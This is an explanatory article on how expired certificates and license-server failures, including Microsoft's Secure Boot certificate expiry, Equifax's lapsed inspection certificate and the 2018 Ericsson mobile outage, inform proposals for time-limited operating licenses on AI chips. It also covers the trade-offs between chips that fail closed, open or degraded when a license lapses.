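# Expired-certificate and license-server outages as evidence about time-limited AI chip licenses

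## How certificates, license servers and proposed AI chip licenses expire

Many devices and programs run only while they hold a valid *credential*, a signed digital statement that they check before trusting something or starting work. Most credentials have a limit, usually an end date. If a credential isn't replaced before it reaches that limit, the device or program may stop even though nothing is broken. Mobile networks, headsets, payment terminals and commercial software have all stopped because a credential expired or the computer that grants permission failed.

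Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed the same kind of time limit for the specialized chips that train and run advanced AI. A chip would work only while it held an unexpired license signed by a regulator or the chip's manufacturer. No such scheme is in force, so the closest evidence of how one might fail comes from past expired-certificate and license-server outages.

### Signatures, certificates and end dates

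A digital signature lets a device confirm who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it since. The *issuer*, whoever signs and supplies credentials, holds two matched numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message, the issuer's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint called a hash, then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. A device with the public key can then test whether the message and signature match. Changing a single character makes the test fail, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

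Checking a signature does not involve the time, so a signature that passes today will also pass in thirty years. An issuer who wants a permission to expire must therefore write the limit into the signed message, and the device must compare that limit with its own clock or counter.

A *certificate* is a signed message that ties a public key to a name, such as a website's address or a device's serial number, and has a start date and an end date. The organisations that issue certificates, called certificate authorities, usually arrange them in a chain. The chain starts with a root certificate, which is signed with its own key. Devices trust the root because their makers installed it in advance. The authority keeps the root's private key locked away and uses it rarely, mostly to sign intermediate certificates. It uses the intermediate certificates' keys for the routine signing of website and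 device certificates. If an intermediate key leaks, the authority can replace it without changing the root on every device.

When a browser opens a secure website, it checks the certificate chain from the bottom up. It uses the intermediate certificate's public key to check the signature on the site's certificate, then the root's public key to check the signature on the intermediate certificate. It also compares the dates on the certificates with the device's clock. A site with a valid certificate can still fail the check if the intermediate certificate has expired or the clock is wrong.

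End dates exist mainly because a credential can stop being trustworthy after it is issued. A company may give up a web address, or a thief may copy a private key without the owner noticing. An issuer can cancel a credential early (*revocation*), but this only works on devices that receive the notice. An end date takes effect even on a device with no network connection, and it limits how long a stolen key stays useful. Regular replacement also lets issuers retire old cryptography.

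A person or program has to obtain and install a new credential before each old one expires. The *slack* is the time left on the current credential when renewal is first attempted. If a ninety-day certificate comes up for renewal with thirty days left, the owner has thirty days to notice and fix a failed attempt. If the owner doesn't fix it in time, the device reaches a *lapse*, the moment at which it has no valid credential, whatever the reason.

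### Permission from a license server

Commercial software often gets permission to run from a *license server*, a computer that software or hardware must contact first. Suppose an engineering firm buys fifty simultaneous uses of a design program. The vendor sends a signed license file, and the firm loads it onto a server in its own building. When an engineer opens the program, it requests one of the fifty uses from the server. The server checks the file, marks one use as taken and grants permission. The program typically repeats the request at intervals, and after some period without an answer it shuts down or switches to a limited mode. Other vendors run the server themselves and have every customer's copy contact it over the internet.

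Unlike a certificate, a license checked through a server can stop working before any end date in the license file. If the server crashes or becomes unreachable, a customer who has paid through next year has no permission to run the program today. Some vendors avoid depending on a server by putting the signed file on the customer's own machine, where the program can check it without a network.

Chip makers have begun to sell hardware functions in a similar way. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licenses that unlock certain functions of a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a deployed precedent. The product shows that a processor can make its own features depend on a license, but its purpose is to charge for features rather than to give a government control over whether the chip runs.

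### Petrie's 2024 design, step by step

Two American policy institutes published reports on the idea of licensing AI chips in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described "operating licenses" as keys that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and compared them to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software. In a RAND Corporation report, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues called their version Offline Licensing. An *operating license* in this sense is a signed message that allows one chip to run for a limited time or a limited amount of work, and is separate from the legal permit to export a chip.

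Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned these outlines into a minimal working design. It lives in the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs when a device starts. Each license is a small file with three pieces of information: the number of the device it is for, a number for the license itself, and an allowance, which Petrie measures in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file. From there the chip proceeds as follows:

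1. When it starts up, or when an earlier allowance has run out, the chip searches its own permanent memory for an unused license. It checks that the device number is its own, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a reasonable figure, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
2. If it finds no such license, it sends an error message requesting one and performs no computation until a valid license arrives.
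3. If it finds one, it records the license number in secure memory, so that the same license cannot serve twice, and adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can now use the chip normally.
4. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At a clock speed of 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup> cycles a second, that comes to

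10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

The figure is an illustration, not a recommended term. A chip that ran all year would use about 54 such licenses. O'Gara and colleagues write that some frontier AI systems rely on more than 100,000 chips, and a cluster of 100,000 would use roughly 14,700 licenses a day. They list handling licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips among the questions that still need research.

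Petrie would let each chip store several licenses, so that work does not stop every time one runs out. In the minimal version, however, a chip that is switched off, even by a power cut, loses whatever remains of the license in use. Memory also limits how many licenses a chip can use. The most secure place to record used licenses is memory that can only change in one direction, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If each license used up one bit, licenses of 6.8 days would exhaust a hundred bits in under two years. Petrie would therefore make each allowance larger, so that renewals come less often.

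For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes a variant in which the chip requests a new license every time it starts. The chip would then be much more like a program that depends on a license server, because it could not restart without a working issuer.

The chip can check a license offline, without a network, and an owner whose chips have no outside connection could send the chips' device numbers to the regulator by email or through a web portal. The word "offline" can mislead, though, because somebody must still approve each request, sign the licenses and deliver them. Petrie would have the regulator decide and sign, and the manufacturer distribute the licenses from its existing servers. A chip can therefore run for days without contacting anyone, but its owner still depends on both organisations to keep doing this work.

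Kulp's list of possible measures, as O'Gara and colleagues reproduce it, includes clock cycles, elapsed time, energy use, arithmetic operations and the volume of data moved to memory. Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they closely track hours of use, which suits a scheme meant only to switch chips on or off.

### Why proponents want licenses to run out

Export controls act mainly at the moment of sale, and afterward the government has little control over the chip. A remote shut-off command would do little against smugglers, who could keep the chip offline. A license that expires requires no such command, because the regulator only has to stop signing new licenses.

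Petrie first proposes using the licenses against theft and smuggling. A stolen chip would work only until its stored licenses ran out. A smuggler would have to keep filing false applications, and if an inspector found chips missing from a data center, the regulator could end those chips' licenses. CNAS adds the case of an owner who refuses a legally required check on how the chips are used. O'Gara and colleagues think the licenses are best suited to exports to countries with a high risk of theft or onward shipment.

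Some proponents want to use licenses more broadly, to stop a great many chips at about the same time. Petrie writes that regulators could delay all licenses if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing among the technical parts of a "Compute Pause Button", a proposed international system for halting AI training above a set scale.

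Licenses can also force owners to update their chips. CNAS wanted users to have to install corrected firmware once someone found a security flaw in a chip's existing version. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how this could work. The report is part of a series on "flexHEG", a design that adds a separate processor to an AI chip to check whether the chip's work complies with agreed rules, and an enclosure to protect both from tampering. The rules would change over time, and an owner who disliked a new rule could choose not to install it, so each license would state a minimum version number. The added processor would block the chip if the installed rules were older than that version, or if the chip had run too long without any license.

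The update itself also needs signatures. The processor computes the hash of the new code and accepts the update only if at least *k* of the *n* authorized parties have validly signed that hash. Petrie and Aarne intend this to prevent any party from imposing excessive restrictions alone.

Short licenses serve all of these purposes better. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner with a three-month license could ignore a new rule for three months. More frequent renewal shortens that period but adds work for the operator, especially at sites that isolate their chips from outside networks. For these sites, they suggest a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, so that licenses can enter but no data can leave.

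Let *L* be the time one license lasts, and let *n* be the number of unused licenses stored on a chip. If new licenses stop arriving, a chip that runs without interruption will continue for between *nL* and (*n* + 1)*L*, depending on how much of the current license remains. With Petrie's sample license and three spares, that is between about 20 and 27 days. This is both the delay before a regulator's decision to halt the chips takes effect and the time an operator has for repairs if renewals fail by mistake. Changing *L* or *n* to shorten the regulator's delay also shortens the operator's repair time, because a chip halts in the same way whether the regulator withheld the license or a faulty server failed to deliver it. Petrie acknowledges this tension, saying that the number of licenses per chip should keep the burden on owners low while still allowing regulators to halt use in an emergency.

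### From proposals toward hardware

Operating licenses for AI chips remain proposals. Early estimates of how soon they could exist were fairly optimistic. Petrie thought a firmware proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six months, since public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, already had the necessary security features. CNAS estimated that a properly hardened system would take 18 months to four years.

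The 2025 reports mostly refined the concept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduced the flexHEG series, which the British research funder ARIA commissioned. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed moving the license check from firmware into the chip's own circuits.

Hardware-enforced licensing was still not ready for use by the spring of 2026. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) drew on published work to grade twenty mechanisms by readiness, and classed this one as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari also objects on political grounds that whoever can withhold the licenses could pressure every country that uses the chips, which many states would find unacceptable.

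Newer papers vary the design. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gives each license an expiry and a computation budget. Deciding whether to sign the next license is a slow process that needs a connection, while a fast process on the chip measures every use against the budget. A fixed ceiling in the hardware limits what any license can grant. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) allows for renewal by physical delivery at sites with no connection. It also notes that chips already in circulation would keep working for a long transition period, so a licensing scheme would at first cover only part of the world's AI hardware.

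*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) counts firmware licensing among the existing proposals but argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats, partly because it would also disrupt unrelated work on the same system. It proposes hardware that slows a chip by degrees instead.

The tools the industry has deployed are more modest than the proposed licenses. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (newer, AI-focused cloud providers) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. It already covers more than 100,000 data center processors. The Chip Security Act is likewise about detecting diverted chips. Congress was still negotiating the bill when Rehman (2026) examined it that month in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. NVIDIA's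 announcement doesn't describe an operating license or anything else that would make a chip stop when a credential expires.

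## What happens at expiry: failing closed, open or degraded

When its credential expires, a device keeps running as before unless its maker programmed it to check the end date and refuse some work once that date has passed.

A device *fails closed* if it stops working when the required credential is missing or invalid. It *fails open* if it keeps working normally, and it *fails degraded* if it keeps working with reduced performance, functions or protection. Suppose a design program loses contact with its license server. If the program shuts down, it has failed closed. If it works as before, it has failed open. If it can still open drawings but can't save them, it has failed degraded.

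Many devices have several functions, and a lapse may stop one while the others keep working. The terms "closed", "open" and "degraded" are therefore precise only when applied to a named function, such as starting up, passing traffic or receiving updates.

Engineers call a device "fail-safe" if it fails into whichever state avoids the harm its designer fears most, which can be open or closed. When the power fails, the electric lock on a fire exit should release, because people may be trapped inside, while the lock on a bank vault should stay shut. A regulator worried about smuggling would consider it safe for an unlicensed AI chip to halt, but a hospital whose software was running on that chip would not.

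### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot is a PC firmware feature that checks software before the operating system loads. The firmware holds a list of trusted certificates and blocks any boot software whose signature doesn't match one of them. It also holds a list of banned software. Microsoft or the PC's maker must sign any change to either list with a key that the firmware already trusts for that purpose.

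Nearly all of this depended on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives their expiry dates. The certificate for approving changes to the lists expired on June 24, 2026. The one for other companies' boot software, including Linux, expired on June 27, and the one for Windows' own boot loader on October 19. Every Windows PC with Secure Boot had carried these certificates since Windows 8 introduced the feature.

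PCs kept starting after all three dates because their firmware does not check them. QEMU, an open-source program for running virtual computers, includes a widely used body of firmware code. According to the notes with that code, its programmers deliberately switched off the expiry check because the firmware has no reliable clock so early in startup.

David Woodhouse, then an engineer at Intel, had given another reason in 2015. He did not want an operating system to have "a built-in obsolescence date", even with a trustworthy clock (quoted in Hollebeek, 2015, *Allow certificate time checks to be disabled*). Hollebeek, of the security company Trustwave, preferred trusted timestamps, where an outside service signs a statement of when the developer signed the code. The device then checks whether the certificate was valid on that day, whatever the date is now. Woodhouse (2015), in the same exchange,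 agreed that this would be great, but replied that many operating systems would no longer start if firmware suddenly began to insist on it.

The end dates still matter because Microsoft stops using a certificate's key to sign new software once the certificate expires. Software signed before then still passes the check. Lukoshko (2026), in *Microsoft 2011 Secure Boot certificates have expired*, told users of AlmaLinux, a free version of Linux, that their systems would start exactly as before. But a PC can verify the signature on new boot software only if the PC's firmware has one of the replacement certificates, which Microsoft created in 2023.

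A PC that misses the replacement therefore fails degraded. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), it still starts normally, runs its applications and installs ordinary Windows updates, but it can't receive new protections for the startup process, including additions to the list of banned software and fixes for newly found flaws. The loss is small on the first day and grows as people discover more flaws. For example, TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) reports that in July Microsoft dealt with 11 boot programs that had a security flaw but whose signatures Secure Boot still accepted.

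Secure Boot tolerates expired certificates, but it fails closed if the firmware doesn't recognise a signature, and this has stopped some PCs during the changeover. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) describes a PC that has already moved to a boot program with a 2023 signature. If its owner resets the firmware to factory settings that include only the 2011 certificates, the PC won't start until the owner restores the missing certificate from a USB drive. Debian (2026), the organisation behind another version of Linux, warns that some new computers have the opposite problem. They accept only the 2023 certificates and reject older software, which has already caused trouble for some users.

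### How the replacement went

Microsoft started late by a common rule of thumb, cited by Debian, that an issuer should begin replacing a certificate halfway through its life. For a fifteen-year certificate from June 2011, that would have been around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and began signing other companies' boot software with them in October 2025, about eight months before the old certificate expired. Windows updates had contained the new certificates since May 2025 but did not install them in the firmware automatically. Microsoft (2026) dates the first automatic installations to January 2026, on PC models it had judged likely to accept the change.

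Installing the new certificates was riskier than letting the old ones expire. Red Hat (2026), which sells a version of Linux to businesses, reports that HP and Fujitsu block the certificate update on some machines until the owner has updated the whole firmware, because earlier attempts had left machines unable to start. Installing the certificates also caused problems with BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, which ties its key to a measurement of the PC's startup settings. If that measurement changes unexpectedly, the user must enter a long recovery key to unlock the disk.

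Microsoft and about a dozen PC makers answered administrators' questions on July 15, 2026, three weeks after the first expiry. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) describes the cases that nobody at the session could resolve. One administrator managed more than 7,000 HP laptops and found in testing that forcing the new certificates onto a machine sent it into BitLocker recovery, even with HP's latest firmware. Another had about 700 HP laptops that accepted some of the new certificates but not the one that approves changes to the lists. People come to such a session because something has gone wrong, so these cases are evidence of what kinds of failure occurred, but not of how common they were.

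Microsoft had paused the update on PCs with known firmware faults. On June 29, five days after the first certificate expired, Microsoft (2026) said that owners of these PCs would have to wait for corrected firmware and that some older models might never get it. All of these PCs would keep starting in the meantime. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported on October 24 that the last of the 2011 certificates had expired and that PCs without replacements were still starting.

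Microsoft could wait only because the PCs did not fail closed. A PC whose certificates have expired can still start Windows, install an update and receive its new certificates months late. If the firmware had enforced the expiry dates, Microsoft would have had to either force a faulty update onto those PCs or let them stop working when their certificates expired. The issuer of an AI chip license that fails closed would face the same choice whenever it found a fault in its own renewal process.

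The same PCs will behave differently when another set of Microsoft certificates expires, on May 17 and June 19, 2027. These certificates let a PC confirm that it has reached a genuine Windows Update server. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that PCs without the replacements will lose access to Windows Update. They will keep running, but updating will fail closed, and someone will have to download the missing update another way.

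### Equifax's uninspected traffic

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had a device that decrypted traffic on its network and inspected it for signs of attack. The device needed a valid certificate to do this. When the certificate expired, the network failed open, and encrypted traffic continued to flow without being inspected.

Attackers got in through a flaw in Equifax's web software in May 2017 and spent 76 days taking personal data on more than 140 million people. On July 29, Equifax's staff installed a new certificate and almost immediately saw suspicious traffic. The US Government Accountability Office wrote in 2018 that the old certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, whereas the House Oversight Committee's report of the same year said the traffic-inspection device had been inactive for 19 months. By either account, inspection had stopped months before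 the attackers got in.

The expired certificate kept Equifax from seeing the attackers, though it wasn't how they got in. The expiry went unnoticed for so long partly because it inconvenienced nobody. By contrast, when an expired certificate cut off mobile data for customers of the British network O2 in December 2018, the failure was widely known within hours. A device that fails open needs a separate alarm because its users have no reason to complain.

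### Browsers and revocation

When a website's certificate has expired, the browser covers the page with a warning. Browsers are much less strict about revocation. Traditionally, the browser checks with a server run by the certificate authority to see whether the authority has canceled the site's certificate. If the server reports a cancellation, the browser blocks the site, but if the server doesn't respond, most browsers load the page anyway, which engineers call "soft-fail".

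The reason is that under a strict rule, a crash at one certificate authority's server would make every site that uses the authority unreachable, even though nothing was wrong with the sites. Hotel and airport networks would also cause problems, because they often block all outside connections until the guest logs in, and the login page may itself need a certificate check.

However, soft-fail has a serious weakness, because an attacker can block the revocation check. Suppose a thief steals a website's private key and the authority revokes the certificate. To impersonate the site, the thief usually has to sit on the network between the victim and the real site, and from there can also block the browser's request to the authority. The browser gets no reply and loads the fake site anyway. Adam Langley, who worked on security for Google's Chrome browser, argued in 2012 that such a check fails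 in exactly the situation it exists for. Browser makers have since moved toward sending out lists of revoked certificates in advance, so that the browser already has the information when it reaches a site.

### Expired routing authorizations

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which tell one another which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to. A network can announce a block that belongs to someone else, by mistake or in order to intercept traffic. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) is a defence against this. The holder of a block signs an authorization that names the network allowed to announce it, and other networks compare each announcement with the authorizations they have collected. There are three possible results:

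- "Valid" means that an authorization covers the addresses and matches the announcement.
- "Invalid" means that at least one authorization covers the addresses but none matches.
- "Not found" means that no authorization covers the addresses at all.

Networks that use RPKI usually reject invalid announcements. They accept those classified as "not found", because many legitimate networks have never signed an authorization.

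When an authorization expires, other networks discard it. In most cases no other authorization covers the same addresses, so the route's validation result changes from "valid" to "not found". This is a degraded failure, because traffic flows as before but without the protection.

Sometimes another authorization still covers the addresses after one expires. Say an internet provider holds 65,536 addresses and has signed an authorization that allows only its own network to announce them. It rents 256 of these to a customer, who announces them from a different network under a second authorization. If the second one expires, the provider's authorization still covers the customer's addresses but allows only the provider's network to announce them. The customer's announcement therefore becomes "invalid", and every network that rejects invalid routes drops it.

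So the effect of an expired credential can depend on a document someone else signed and on rules in equipment someone else owns. The customer could test its own routers thoroughly and still not learn what would happen at expiry.

### Why an enforcement license is expected to fail closed

PC owners benefit from new startup protections and Equifax wanted its traffic inspected, so both had good reason to keep their credentials current. An operating license, by contrast, may be meant to restrain the chip's owner. A smuggler who has a chip controls its power supply, its network connection and every message that reaches it.

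Suppose that chip failed open. If the regulator learned of the smuggling and stopped signing licenses for the chip, it would keep running at full speed after its last license expired. The smuggler could defeat the control by unplugging the network cable or refusing to install a license with unwelcome conditions, without forging a signature or tampering with the hardware. A thief can similarly get past a browser's revocation check by blocking the response.

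A chip cannot reliably detect why it has no license. The regulator may have refused one, the owner may have blocked its delivery, or the issuer's server may have broken down. Anything the chip lets an honest owner do during a breakdown, it therefore also lets an evader do indefinitely. This is why Petrie's design and Petrie and Aarne's later one both fail closed.

The case for failing closed is strongest where the risk of theft or smuggling is high, partly because it assumes that the regulator has no other way to enforce the license. A well-known cloud company in a cooperative country has buildings that inspectors can visit and money that courts can take. For such a company, it might be enough for the chip to keep running and record each unlicensed hour in a tamper-proof log, since the company would have to answer for those hours later. The log would be useless against someone whose chips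 the regulator can't find.

The owner must also be unable to remove the check. If a smuggler can replace the firmware with a version that skips the license test, the chip will run without a license, whatever its designers intended. Honest owners would leave the original firmware in place and would still risk an accidental halt.

### A license that fails degraded

A chip could instead slow down when its license lapses, using the throttling hardware that researchers proposed in 2026. Let *r* be the share of normal speed it keeps, so that *r* = 0 is failing closed and *r* = 1 is failing open. An honest owner whose license lapses for *d* days loses the equivalent of (1 − *r*)*d* days of full-speed work per chip. An evader who never renews still gets the equivalent of *rT* days of full-speed work per chip over *T* days.

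The table compares several rules in two cases, an accidental ten-day lapse and an evader who runs a chip for a year. The speeds and periods are illustrative. Each period starts at the lapse, after the chip has used up any stored licenses.

| What the chip does after a lapse | Work an honest owner loses in ten days | Work an evader gets in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 10 days | none |
| Runs at 10% speed indefinitely | 9 days | 36.5 days |
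| Runs at full speed for 30 days, then stops | none | 30 days |
| Runs at full speed for 3 days and at 10% for 30 more, then stops | 6.3 days | 6 days |
| Runs at full speed indefinitely | none | 365 days |

A permanent slow mode does badly here because it saves the honest owner only one day's worth of computing for every ten days without a license, while an evader with 100,000 chips keeps the equivalent of 10,000 working chips indefinitely. The thirty-day grace period is better for the honest owner and, over a year, also gives the evader less computing power. But a regulator who wanted to halt a dangerous AI system would have to wait another thirty days, whereas the slow mode removes nine-tenths of the computing power as soon as the license expires. Storing more licenses on the chip would cause the same kind of delay.

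Slowing every function by the same proportion is also a crude way to degrade a chip. An expired chip could instead keep only the functions that are worth more to an honest owner than to an evader. Saving the current state of a training run is a good candidate, since it takes little computation and prevents the loss of completed work. A chip could also keep working alone but lose its fast connections to other chips, which large training runs need. An evader could then still use it to run a finished model small enough to fit on one chip. A regulator concerned with training new systems might tolerate that, but one who wants a stolen chip to be worthless would not.

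Under the rule that allows three days at full speed and then thirty at a tenth of it, the chip fails degraded first and closed later. An evader gets only six days' worth of full-speed work before the chip stops. An honest owner gets just over a month to repair a broken renewal, though the chip runs slowly for most of that time. The regulator gives up the ability to halt the chip on the day its license ends.

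## The Ericsson certificate expiry of December 2018

At 04:30 British time on December 6, 2018, a certificate expired in some of the network software that the Swedish company Ericsson sells to mobile operators. O2, one of Britain's largest operators, lost its data service and needed almost 23 hours to restore it fully. SoftBank's 4G network in Japan failed at 13:39 local time, nine minutes after the expiry, and stayed down for four hours and 25 minutes.

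Ericsson acknowledged the fault the same day. In *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018), the company reported that the fault lay in two versions of one product and that an initial analysis pointed to an expired certificate as the main issue. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, later gave a fuller account in *O2 network outage* (2019), its decision on whether O2 had broken the law. SoftBank's engineers also gave a fuller account of their own outage to two panels of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

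### What the software does in a mobile network

The product, SGSN-MME, combines two control functions. The MME (Mobility Management Entity) manages 4G phones' connections to the network. When someone switches on a 4G phone, the nearest base station (the radio equipment for that area) passes the phone's request to the MME. The MME checks the subscriber against the operator's customer database, records which area the phone is in, and instructs other equipment to open a path between the phone and the internet. It updates the record as the phone moves so the network can find the phone. The SGSN (Serving GPRS Support Node) does similar work for data on the older 2G and 3G networks.

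A phone needs the MME to open the connection that carries web pages and videos, but that traffic doesn't pass through the MME itself. If every MME in a network stops, no 4G phone can get online, even though the base stations keep transmitting and the cables between them still work.

Traditional voice calls use separate switches, but at times O2's customers couldn't make calls or receive messages, according to Ofcom's later account. Five days after the outage, a government minister had incorrectly told the House of Lords that only data had failed (Hansard, *Tuesday 11th December 2018*, 2018). O2 had warned of trouble with voice calls on the day, and Tech Monitor (2018) quotes its explanation that demand on the network was high. SoftBank's customers lost 4G voice calls as well as data, and their phones switched to the 3G network, which then became congested.

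### How the certificate stopped the switches

SoftBank described the mechanism to one of the ministry's panels in January 2019. One program inside each switch monitored the health of the rest. It read information such as the operating load over an encrypted connection that needed a valid certificate. When the certificate expired, the program could no longer get its readings. Ericsson had designed the switch to restart after a serious internal fault, and the missing readings counted as one. Restarting couldn't fix the problem, because the certificate was still expired.

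On this account, the switches failed closed even though nothing was wrong with the functions that connect phones. The previous version of the software had no such certificate, and SoftBank had run it for ten months. After the outage, SoftBank and the developer began working out which faults justified a restart. If a fault did not affect service, the switch would keep running and issue a warning.

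To guard against equipment failure, SoftBank had set up its switching centers in eastern and western Japan so that either could take over for the other. But all the switches ran the same version of the software, with the same expiry date, so they all failed at the same time.

SoftBank introduced the new software version gradually between March 14 and April 26, 2018, running it alongside the old one to confirm that it worked. If the certificate had expired during those six weeks, the switches still on the old version should have kept working. Once the rollout was complete, all the switches ran the new version, so SoftBank no longer had that protection.

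### An end date the operators couldn't see

An operator normally obtains a certificate from a certificate authority, installs it and can read its expiry date. Ericsson had instead hard-coded this certificate into the software before delivery, so SoftBank couldn't see the date and could replace the certificate only by replacing the software. Nobody had planned a renewal, which left no spare time before the certificate expired.

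The certificate came with an added feature that another party had requested, according to *電気通信事故検証会議（第６回）議事要旨* (2019), the minutes of a Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications panel that reviews telecom accidents. SoftBank therefore seems to have received the expiry date with a feature it had not asked for. It had not neglected an upgrade either, since the version had been in use for about nine months, slightly less time than the previous one.

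Members of the panel disagreed about what Ericsson should have done. One argued that a certificate issued outside the public system of authorities didn't need a short life and that a distant end date would have avoided the outage. This member suspected that the engineer who chose the date hadn't thought about it. Another said that no length is correct in itself and that what matters is managing the renewal. A date well beyond the software's working life would probably have prevented this failure. However, operators sometimes keep equipment longer than its maker expects, and a longer-lived certificate gives people more time to forget it exists.

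### Two recoveries

O2 assembled its major incident team at 04:50, twenty minutes after the expiry, and contacted Ericsson. According to Ofcom, identifying a successful fix took about 12 hours because the cause was so unusual. O2 had restored 2G and 3G data by 21:30. It began restoring 4G at 23:30 and finished at 03:12 on December 7.

SoftBank also misdiagnosed the fault at first. Base stations and other equipment were sending alarms from all over the country, and the switches' logs were stored inside the failed switches. The engineers looked for something that the eastern and western centers shared, and suspected the transmission links. Staff had been working on transmission equipment that day, so the engineers first undid that work. They finished disconnecting the suspect equipment at 15:04, but nothing improved. They did not identify the switches as the likely fault until 15:54.

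According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＩＰネットワーク設備委員会（第45回）議事概要* (2019), the minutes of the other panel, SoftBank had by then learned from Ericsson, first that operators abroad had failed at the same moment, and later that all of them used the same version of the software. It concluded that a different version should work, whatever the cause turned out to be. SoftBank routinely kept several earlier versions on a backup server, and at 16:22 it began loading one onto every switch.

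| Stage | O2, time since expiry | SoftBank, time since expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Service fails | at once | 9 minutes |
| Operator has a workable repair | about 12 hours | under 3 hours |
| First large part of service returns | 17 hours (2G and 3G) | 4 hours 5 minutes (western Japan) |
| Full service returns | 22 hours 42 minutes | 4 hours 34 minutes |

SoftBank's network was back to normal at 09:04 British time, more than seven hours before O2 had a fix. The best explanation for SoftBank's speed is that it had saved a copy of the old software. Hiroshi Esaki, a member of the ministry's panel, praised the company for keeping one and said he had heard that others had not. SoftBank also saved time by acting before it had found the expired certificate.

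O2's slowness is harder to explain, because Ofcom doesn't describe O2's fix or say whether O2 had an older software version it could safely reload. O2 also had more to repair, since it had lost data on all three generations of its network, whereas SoftBank's 3G switches had kept working. The comparison shows the value of having a tested way to return to older software, but it isn't evidence that either company had better engineers.

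### Why service returned in stages

O2 took about 12 hours to find the fix and nearly 11 more to restore service to everyone. A phone that has lost its network registration must register again, which requires several messages between the phone, the switch and the customer database. These registrations are normally spread over many hours, but after a national outage millions of phones attempt them at once.

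Suppose, purely for illustration, that a network can register 5,000 phones a second. Registering 25 million would take

25,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 5,000 seconds ≈ 83 minutes,

provided that each phone tried exactly once. Phones that receive no answer try again, however, so a slow network attracts still more requests. The repaired switches can then become overloaded and fail a second time. To prevent this, an operator readmits customers in groups and waits for the load to settle.

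Ofcom accepted that O2 had to work in phases for this reason, given how many systems had failed. The gradual return of data still disrupted some calls and texts. SoftBank restricted 4G traffic at 14:57, while still searching for the fault. Service returned in western Japan 29 minutes earlier than in the rest of the country.

Ofcom's *Connected Nations 2019* (2019) describes a new working group between the regulator and the industry, whose agenda includes both recovery after mass outages and more redundancy in the equipment that controls networks.

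### How many customers, and what they received

Ofcom counts 25 million direct O2 customers. Many press reports, including Engadget (2018), gave 32 million. iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* explains that the larger figure includes customers of other brands, such as Sky Mobile, that rent capacity on O2's network. Ofcom acknowledges that these customers lost service too.

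The ministry's figure for SoftBank is about 30.6 million lines, while Engadget gave the company's total of 40 million mobile customers. One subscriber may have more than one line, such as a phone and a home internet device, so adding the British and Japanese totals wouldn't give a count of people.

Ofcom compares outages by multiplying the number of customers by the hours of lost service, and regards anything over a million customer-hours as particularly significant. O2's outage comes to about 570 million customer-hours. SoftBank's comes to about 135 million, although it involved more lines. Both figures are upper limits, because they are calculated as if every customer lost all service until the last switch was working.

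The number of countries affected is less certain. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) relays a report from Ericsson that operators in 11 countries had the same failure at the same time. OpenSignal's *Multiple operators across the globe hit simultaneously by Ericsson network outage* (2018) analyzed measurements from phones on hundreds of networks and found a sudden, significant loss of 4G at three operators: O2, SoftBank and Vietnam's Mobifone. The two accounts are compatible if the other outages were small or brief, but Ericsson refused to name the customers involved. Telstra, the Australian operator and a major Ericsson customer, told iTnews that it had no trouble.

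The outages affected people who had no contract with either company. Electronic signs in London stopped showing live bus times. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports that some shoppers in Japan couldn't make payments by phone, that delivery services relying on SoftBank phones were disrupted, and that customers crowded into the company's shops. Emergency calls were the most serious concern, but the chair of the ministry's technical panel noted that people could still make them over 3G, with some delay.

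O2 gave its monthly customers a credit worth two days' charges. Prepaid customers received an extra 10 percent on a top-up in January, and mobile broadband customers received a 10 percent discount on a purchase that month, according to BTW Media, which cites the annual report of O2's parent company, Telefónica. *Ericsson facing £100 million damages bill for network outage* (2018) reported that Ericsson might face a claim of more than £100 million. BTW Media found no published settlement between the companies.

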